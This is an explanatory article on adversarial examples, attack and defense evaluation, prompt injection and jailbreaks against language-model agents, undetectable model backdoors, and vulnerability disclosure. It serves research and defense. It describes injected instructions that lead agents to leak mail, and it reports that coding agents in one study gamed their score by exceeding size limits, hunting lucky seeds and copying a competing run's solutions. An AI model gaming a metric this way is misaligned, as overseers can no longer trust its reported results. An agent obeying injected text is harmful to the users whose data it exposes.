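# Adversarial robustness: the cycle of attack and patching, and formal verification of neural networks

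## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The term comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that the neural network AlexNet labeled correctly and computed a faint pattern to add to each one. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labeled every one in the paper's illustration an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

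Ordinary noise does far less damage than adversarial distortion, because the failures depend much more on the direction of a change than on its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed distortions of about 0.06 to bring a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

Developers usually respond to adversarial examples by attacking the model themselves, collecting the inputs that fool it and retraining on them, after which attackers find new ones. The alternative is formal verification, which tries to prove before deployment that no input in a stated set causes a stated failure. Both approaches require someone to specify first which inputs the defense should cover.

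### Spam filters came first

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the first work on adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) without making the message hard to read. Biggio and Roli point out that the many accounts starting with the image results of 2013 and 2014 begin about a decade too late. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still describe the 2014 date as a widespread misconception.

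Spammers were doing this for money at the same time. They misspelled words that filters penalized and padded messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with text recognition. Spammers then added noise to the images so that text recognition failed.

Gradient-based attacks on neural networks also came out of this security work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online later. Such a detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and raises an alarm when the score is positive. The attack changes the file step by step in the direction that lowers g fastest, and keeps the result within a maximum distance d_max of the original file. This limit represents how much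 an attacker can change in practice. A spammer can alter only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning, and someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot easily remove any.

### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). Biggio and Roli distinguish poisoning attacks, which alter a model's training data, from attacks that alter only the inputs to a finished model. Adversarial examples belong to the second group.

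Attackers are classified by their knowledge of the model, mainly as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and trained parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. A black-box attacker can only query the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores or only its final answer.

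Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the results on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and fed them to a smaller one, which got 20.3% of them wrong but made no errors on digits with larger random noise. Partly for this reason, researchers mostly test defenses under white-box access, which gives the worst case. A defense that depends on the secrecy of its design also fails once the design leaks.

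What the attacker may change is the perturbation set, written B(x): all the inputs that the attacker may substitute for a given input x. For images it is nearly always a ball around x,

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε },

where ε is the attacker's budget and the bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Two norms dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, every color value of every pixel may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, all at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it works as a total budget that the attacker can spread or concentrate. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, and for the same ℓ2 budget an attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white and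 leave the rest alone.

Local robustness at x then has a short definition. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for x, the model is locally robust at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

An adversarial example is a counterexample to that statement. The formula compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the true label, so a classifier that answers "ostrich" to everything is locally robust everywhere. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the true label y to define robust error, as the probability that B(x) contains some x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. The ball is also only a proxy for the changes people care about, which are those that leave the content of the picture intact. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel preserves its content but can be a very large change in either norm.

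### How many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, each weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and a given image scores +0.8. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by the full 8/255 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way, and the total is

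3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The score falls from +0.8 to about −0.16, and the predicted class flips. (The sum ignores pixels already at pure black or white, which can move in only one direction.) If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, the changes would mostly have canceled out, and the score would typically have moved by less than 0.02.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε causes a worst-case shift of ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift grows in proportion to n. A 784-pixel digit image with the same weights would lose only about 0.25 and keep its class.

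The same reasoning yields a fast attack on networks that are not linear. Let J be the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient computation, and for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, it is exactly the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball. There it raised the error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, at ε = 0.25. At the same budget a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that network on digits with random noise added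 barely helped; its error on attacked digits was still 86% to 90%, depending on the noise. Later attacks take many small steps in place of one large one.

### Why such inputs exist

There is no agreed answer. Three older explanations each have real evidence behind them, and a fourth has gathered support since 2025.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. They argued that networks inherit the weakness of linear classifiers because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The main evidence is that their one-step attack succeeds and that purely linear models are vulnerable too. The vulnerability of linear models rules out explanations based only on the complexity of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and compute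 a single linear function within each. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This counts against the strict account but not against the weaker claim that the gradient at x is a good enough guide for an attacker, since a function can change slope many times and still rise along the path.

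A second explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function of the input and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation using changes within the perturbation set. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people never notice.

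In their central experiment, they picked a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and then relabeled the image with it. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with a picture of a dog labeled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. It still scored 43.7% when they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that everything visible in the picture pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore carry real information about the classes.

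Non-robust features exist and networks use them, but not every adversarial example may work this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether examples that fool one network also shift the predictions of four others, identical except for their random starting weights. At small budgets, a sizable share did not. These examples seem to exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. In a related test, about 86% of examples built not to transfer were classified correctly again after a random flip, crop or similar alteration of the image. Larger budgets mostly produced examples that do exploit predictive features. Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features was supposed to give a robust network. At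 ε = 8/255, that network had 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for one trained directly on attacks, so the stripping was far from complete. The description "features people do not use" also needs qualifying, because *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks gave for the same image and found recognizable shapes, in one case a frog's.

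Schmidt and colleagues offer a third explanation, a shortage of data. They analyze two classes of points, each scattered around its own center in d dimensions. In the setting they chose, one labeled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. A classifier that also withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε needs on the order of ε²√d examples, and no learning method can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. The theorem concerns an idealized distribution, but real training shows a similar pattern. A network trained on attacks against CIFAR-10 fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, yet it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, the best published figure in 2018. The figure was about 90% for handwritten digits, which are close to pure black and white, so the need for extra data evidently depends on the kind of data.

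The newer proposal attributes adversarial examples to how networks store what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An attacker can then alter a target feature by changing many unrelated features that each overlap with it slightly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy models that more superposition increased vulnerability and that training on attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only the second effect, and only by an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps in small synthetic networks to predict the best perturbation, and the attacks they then ran matched it closely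 (cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it adds to the older explanations without replacing them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to the second explanation, arguing that training on attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features and so leaves fewer to pack in.

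These accounts are compatible, and several are probably true. If the feature account is even partly right, adversarial examples are a by-product of training a network to be accurate, so eliminating the ones an attacker has already found does not remove the cause.

### Bounds from two sides

The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Computing this share exactly is intractable for most networks of practical size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it instead.

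Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may succeed on inputs where earlier attacks failed. The measured number can therefore only fall as attacks improve. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which there is a proof that the model classifies every point in the perturbation set correctly. It is a lower bound, because proof methods often fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe.

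Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best attack fails on 550 of these, and a proof certifies 400 as robust. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%, and the status of 150 images is unknown. A new attack could show that some of these are vulnerable, and a better proof method could show that some are robust. Both bounds apply only to the perturbation set used to compute them. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to changes of 9/255 or to rotations.

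### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The definitions fit less well for language models, whose inputs and outputs are text. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two problems. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer by using an input that makes the model give an answer it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. A model with access to the user's mailbox might then forward private messages to a stranger.

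Neither attack has an agreed perturbation set. An image attacker starts from a particular picture and has to stay close to it. A jailbreaker can write any text, of any length, without starting from an existing one, and whoever writes a malicious web page controls the page. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve its meaning, so the number of changed characters or words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual constraint on attacks in this area as none. Researchers can still prove something about a narrow set, such as every way of swapping words in a prompt for synonyms, but attackers don't have to stay inside it.

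The other half of the robustness formula, f(x′) = f(x), is also hard to apply to language models. With a classifier, we can simply check whether the two labels match, but two answers from a language model can differ in every word and be equally harmless, and human raters disagree about what counts as harmful. Most evaluations therefore report an attack success rate on a fixed list of forbidden requests, with a second language model as the judge. The result depends on how hard the attackers tried and how good the judge is.

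## How are vulnerabilities found, and why do published defenses keep failing?

Researchers find adversarial examples by repeatedly changing an input to make the model's answer worse, while keeping the input within the perturbation set. The methods differ mainly in what the attacker gets back after each change, which may be an exact gradient, a numerical score or only the final answer.

### Projected gradient descent

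The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget ε in one step, so it depends on the gradient at x remaining a good guide some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an image x with true label y, one run goes as follows:

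1. Choose a random starting point x₀ inside the perturbation set B(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J at the current point, and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If that step has left B(x), move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the model's answer is wrong.

For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 2 and 3 together are

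xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The projection is simple in this case because each color value has its own limit. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move a value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to 105. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The value stays there unless the sign of its gradient flips, which can happen because the other values are changing too. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change by a common factor until its length is ε.

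A PGD run can end on a local peak of the loss that is too low to change the model's answer. Attackers therefore restart from new random points, and a tester counts an image as robust only if every run fails. Madry and colleagues checked how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, which suggests that more restarts would rarely help. They acknowledged that the test does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

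### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. A small color image has 3,072 values, so each step takes at least that many queries. Random search usually takes fewer queries overall. The attacker changes a random patch of the image, keeps the change if the score for the correct class drops, and then tries another patch. If the model returns only its final answer, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually toward the original, rejecting any move that restores the correct answer. Trial and error also works outside classification, for example against Go-playing systems.

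Attacks that transfer from a substitute model need even less contact with the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) sent images of digits to a classifier hosted by MetaMind and trained their own network on the labels it returned. They then used their network's gradients to create adversarial images, and the hosted classifier got 84% of them wrong.

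These weaker attacks are also a check on the stronger ones. PGD has more information to work with, so if random search or transfer beats it on some model, the gradient is a poor guide for the attack, and the robust accuracy measured with PGD is too high.

### Re-evaluations of image defenses

Defensive distillation was an early defense that failed. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, and its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked it with a differently designed loss and succeeded on every image. Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they defeated all ten of the detection methods they tested. A detector is itself a network or a statistical test with a score, so they minimized a single loss that covered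 both the classifier and the detector.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the rounded image is close to the original, so an attacker can still apply the rounding and ignore it only when computing the gradient. Other defenses transformed each image at random, so the gradient from one query was little use for the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

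"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two defenses trained the network on inputs generated by attacks.

After this, researchers proposing new defenses generally knew that they had to run adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses whose developers had tried to do so, and circumvented all of them. The new attacks used no new principle. Each required a close reading of the defense and a loss function that matched what the defense computed.

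Croce and Hein (2020) tried to reduce errors in robustness testing with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradient, so hidden gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became the usual minimum test for image classifiers. Because the suite is fixed, it can still miss a weakness that an attack designed for the particular defense would find.

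Defenses continued to fail after 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, including nine in a single 2022 study. In 2024, Carlini broke Sabre, a defense presented at a major security conference that year. According to the subtitle of his paper, *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, fixing one line of code broke Sabre.

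Most of these defenses were flawed from the start, but the first tests were too weak to reveal it. A defense's inventors are usually the first to measure its robust accuracy, and they have little reason to keep looking for attacks once the known ones fail. Schwinn and colleagues blame a focus on benchmark numbers over rigorous evaluation, and note that later researchers often broke a defense with standard attacks that already existed when it was published.

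### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers eventually had an attack on image classifiers that they could mostly trust, called PGD. It reliably breaks undefended classifiers of any size, so its failure against a defended one is some evidence that the defense works. Schwinn and colleagues argued in February 2025 that no comparable attack existed for language models. Automated attacks often fell well short of complete success even against models with no added defense, and people writing jailbreaks by hand did better. A low success rate could therefore mean either a strong defense or a weak attack.

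Gradient attacks are harder on text than on images, partly because text is discrete. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient but can't adjust a word slightly, so they have to use the gradient to guess which replacement might work and then test it. The number of possible texts also grows exponentially with length. According to Nasr and colleagues, a well-known gradient attack on text makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

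Testers also lose some of their sanity checks when they move from images to text. An image attack with no limit on the perturbation must succeed, because the attacker can swap in a picture of something else, so if it fails, the test is broken. This check doesn't work for text, because even unrestricted automated attacks can fail against a language model.

Scoring attacks also introduces errors. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which language models acting as judges did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that their own attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which is little evidence about the defense, so they checked successful attacks by hand. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of 12 attacks and 13 judges, reports bugs, inconsistent threat models and undisclosed judging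 rules in existing test code, which make results hard to compare.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Despite the repeated failure of image defenses, most developers of language-model defenses were still testing against fixed lists of old attacks in 2025. In October of that year, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions re-tested twelve of these defenses. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

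The twelve work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds text to the prompt that its developers optimized against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor put a separate detector around the model.
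- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and raises an alarm if the suspicious text stops it from doing so. MELON runs an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from the material it read.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with the methods they thought most likely to work, drawn from four families of search. All four families repeat the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. Gradient attacks use the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and another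 model grades the results from 1 to 10. The fourth family is human attackers.

The three defenses based on training did no better than the others. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but evolutionary search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and bypassed Data Sentinel every time.

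Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. They ran the comparison on seven of the defenses and with no defense. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
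|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense in place. A developer who used only that test would have concluded that the model was fully secure with any defense or with none. Some defenses lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks, most clearly PIGuard, but PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break the GPT-5 Mini combinations too, though they did not show this. The successful searches took few queries, with a median of between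 13 and 46 before the first success against Gemini.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's steps as it read their text, but they didn't know whether a defense was present. In the 29 scenarios that both people and evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favors the people because it treats hundreds of them as a single attacker and counts only one run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

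Some of the same defenses look stronger when measured by the share of submissions that succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON would probably stop most casual attackers, but it didn't stop people who could keep trying.

The study's benchmarks and attacks vary between defenses, so its figures can't be used to rank all twelve. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an attack on such a system was bound to fail. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that people helped produce many of the attacks, which makes the evaluation hard to reproduce or scale.

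### AI agents that search for attacks

Ma and colleagues automated the process under stricter conditions. The only feedback their attack gets is whether an injected instruction worked, and it has no information about which defense is running. A language model reviews a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes a reason for their success or failure, and writes the next one. In tests of ten defenses, fixed attacks often made the defenses look much better than they were. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent. The adaptive attacks raised it against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. Attacks worked best when the user told the agent to do whatever the material said, without naming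 a specific action.

The same pattern holds for agents that operate websites from screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker a description of each defense, but not its weights, and up to ten rounds of feedback. Across 21 combinations of agent type and defense, the attacker got the agent to complete a harmful action about 92% of the time on average. Attacks that succeeded against one agent also worked on others without further search.

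In these studies, researchers design the search and a language model generates the candidates. AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can also do the researchers' part. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published image defenses, along with 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The language-model agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. It breaks the defense if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

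In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent on published code, breaking 11 of the 51 implementations. The researchers split the job into stages to see where the agent got stuck. It got 31 of the defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, built a working one-step attack on 13, and built a working PGD attack on 11. It never found the fix for defenses with obfuscated gradients. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in version 1 of the TensorFlow library.

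Carlini and colleagues report higher scores in the version published that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the exercises, and several agents combined broke 37% and 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises (75%) but broke only 13% of the published defenses, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on real code. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these figures are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

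By 2026, agents could improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks on language models, a fixed computing budget and a script that scored each new method. The agents repeatedly wrote variants, tested them and used the results to try again. The best variants beat every earlier method, including versions tuned by a conventional optimizer. The researchers then used methods the agents had developed on small, unrelated models to make the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign print a fixed word. These methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

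Most of the gain came from recombining known techniques and adjusting their settings. An agent that started with only one earlier method did far worse. Some agents gamed the score. One lengthened its attacks beyond the allowed size and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its training score but not its results on new targets. Another looked up the solutions of a competing run on the same computers. The methods require the target's weights, so they do not apply directly to models that a company keeps on its own servers. Even so, the study proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum that any new defense should withstand, which seems reasonable at this price.

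### What a failed search leaves open

Attacks can prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defense and fail. The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single prompt injection succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Against Claude Opus 5, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. These figures don't measure how often an attacker would succeed with a thousand attempts.

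Testing every input is impossible. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small color image can take up to 17 settings, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that fails. A million random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about three random inputs in a million fail.

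A guided search finds failures much more effectively than sampling because the gradient, or the score, usually points toward one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can remove that guidance for a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret key change the model's answer. The paper gives two main constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

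The first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The trainer adds a component that reads certain fine details of the input as a signed message and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. With the secret key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge one. If secure signature schemes exist, no tester with a feasible amount of computation can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This holds only for testers who query the model, since someone who inspects its internals might notice the signature check.

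The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that learn from random Fourier features, which are cosine waves running through the input space in random directions. The trainer follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random draw of directions, so that adding one secret vector to an input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every feature and flips the model's answer. Telling the tampered directions from randomly drawn ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

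This second result also limits formal verification. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored model as robust to changes as large as the secret vector, because it isn't. If a fast, sound verifier certified honestly trained models of the same kind, its output could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So no fast, sound verifier can certify honestly trained models of this kind as robust to changes that large.

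Both constructions require a malicious trainer, and neither implies that ordinary training produces such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger version only for simple models, not for deep networks trained in the usual way. They also show that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. If the correct answer changes only gradually from one input to the next, averaging the model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input keeps the small change that triggers the backdoor from having much effect.

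## How are flaws in a trained model disclosed?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product mostly follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company that makes it first and publish once the company has had time to fix the flaw. AI companies have adopted this procedure, but it assumes that the product is made of code, in which a programmer can find and correct the faulty lines.

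### How it works for ordinary software

A typical case has four steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and reserves an identifier for it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, the standard public list of software flaws.
3. Programmers correct the code, and the vendor releases a new version. Until then, both sides keep the details secret.
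4. The vendor publishes the identifier, a description and the affected versions. The finder gets credit and sometimes a payment, called a bug bounty.

Users can tell from the published entry whether they need to update. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists a flaw in the coding platform GitLab that let attackers use prompt injection to extract a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The entry lists three ranges of affected versions, the first from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, and each range ends at the release that contains the fix.

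People who find flaws usually set a deadline so that vendors can't delay forever. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers and passes them on to vendors, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser had a shorter median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outside Google.

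### A flaw with no vendor

In March 2020, CERT/CC tried to fit adversarial examples into this system. CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure when a flaw affects several vendors. It defines a vulnerability broadly as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses the same definition. Because the definition doesn't require a programming error, it includes a classifier that an attacker can fool.

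CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163 covers neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, as nearly all are. CERT/CC attributed the vulnerability to the algorithm rather than to any particular product, so it notified no vendors and left the components of the severity score blank. It knew of no specific practical solution. It generally advised training and testing models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection, and protecting the model with ordinary security measures.

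The note's formal statement is a little too strong. It describes an attacker who changes the network's answer by moving the input less than "some arbitrary" ε. If that means any ε, however small, it is false for most inputs. A network's scores change continuously, so when one class has a clear lead, a small enough change to the input won't alter the answer. The practical point still holds, though, and the note lists no version that fixes the problem, as version 17.6.5 did for GitLab.

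### Whether a flaw in a model gets a CVE

The CVE Program has not settled how to treat flaws in models. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, heard in January 2025 that a working group was still clarifying when AI-related flaws should receive identifiers. By October the board had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and flaws in the code that loads model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. No final version of the playbook appears to be public.

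The CVE Program has since moved much of its attention to a different problem, the volume of ordinary software flaws that AI systems now find. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on this problem (CVE Program, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently received temporary authority to assign CVEs, but only for vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software, not for flaws in the models.

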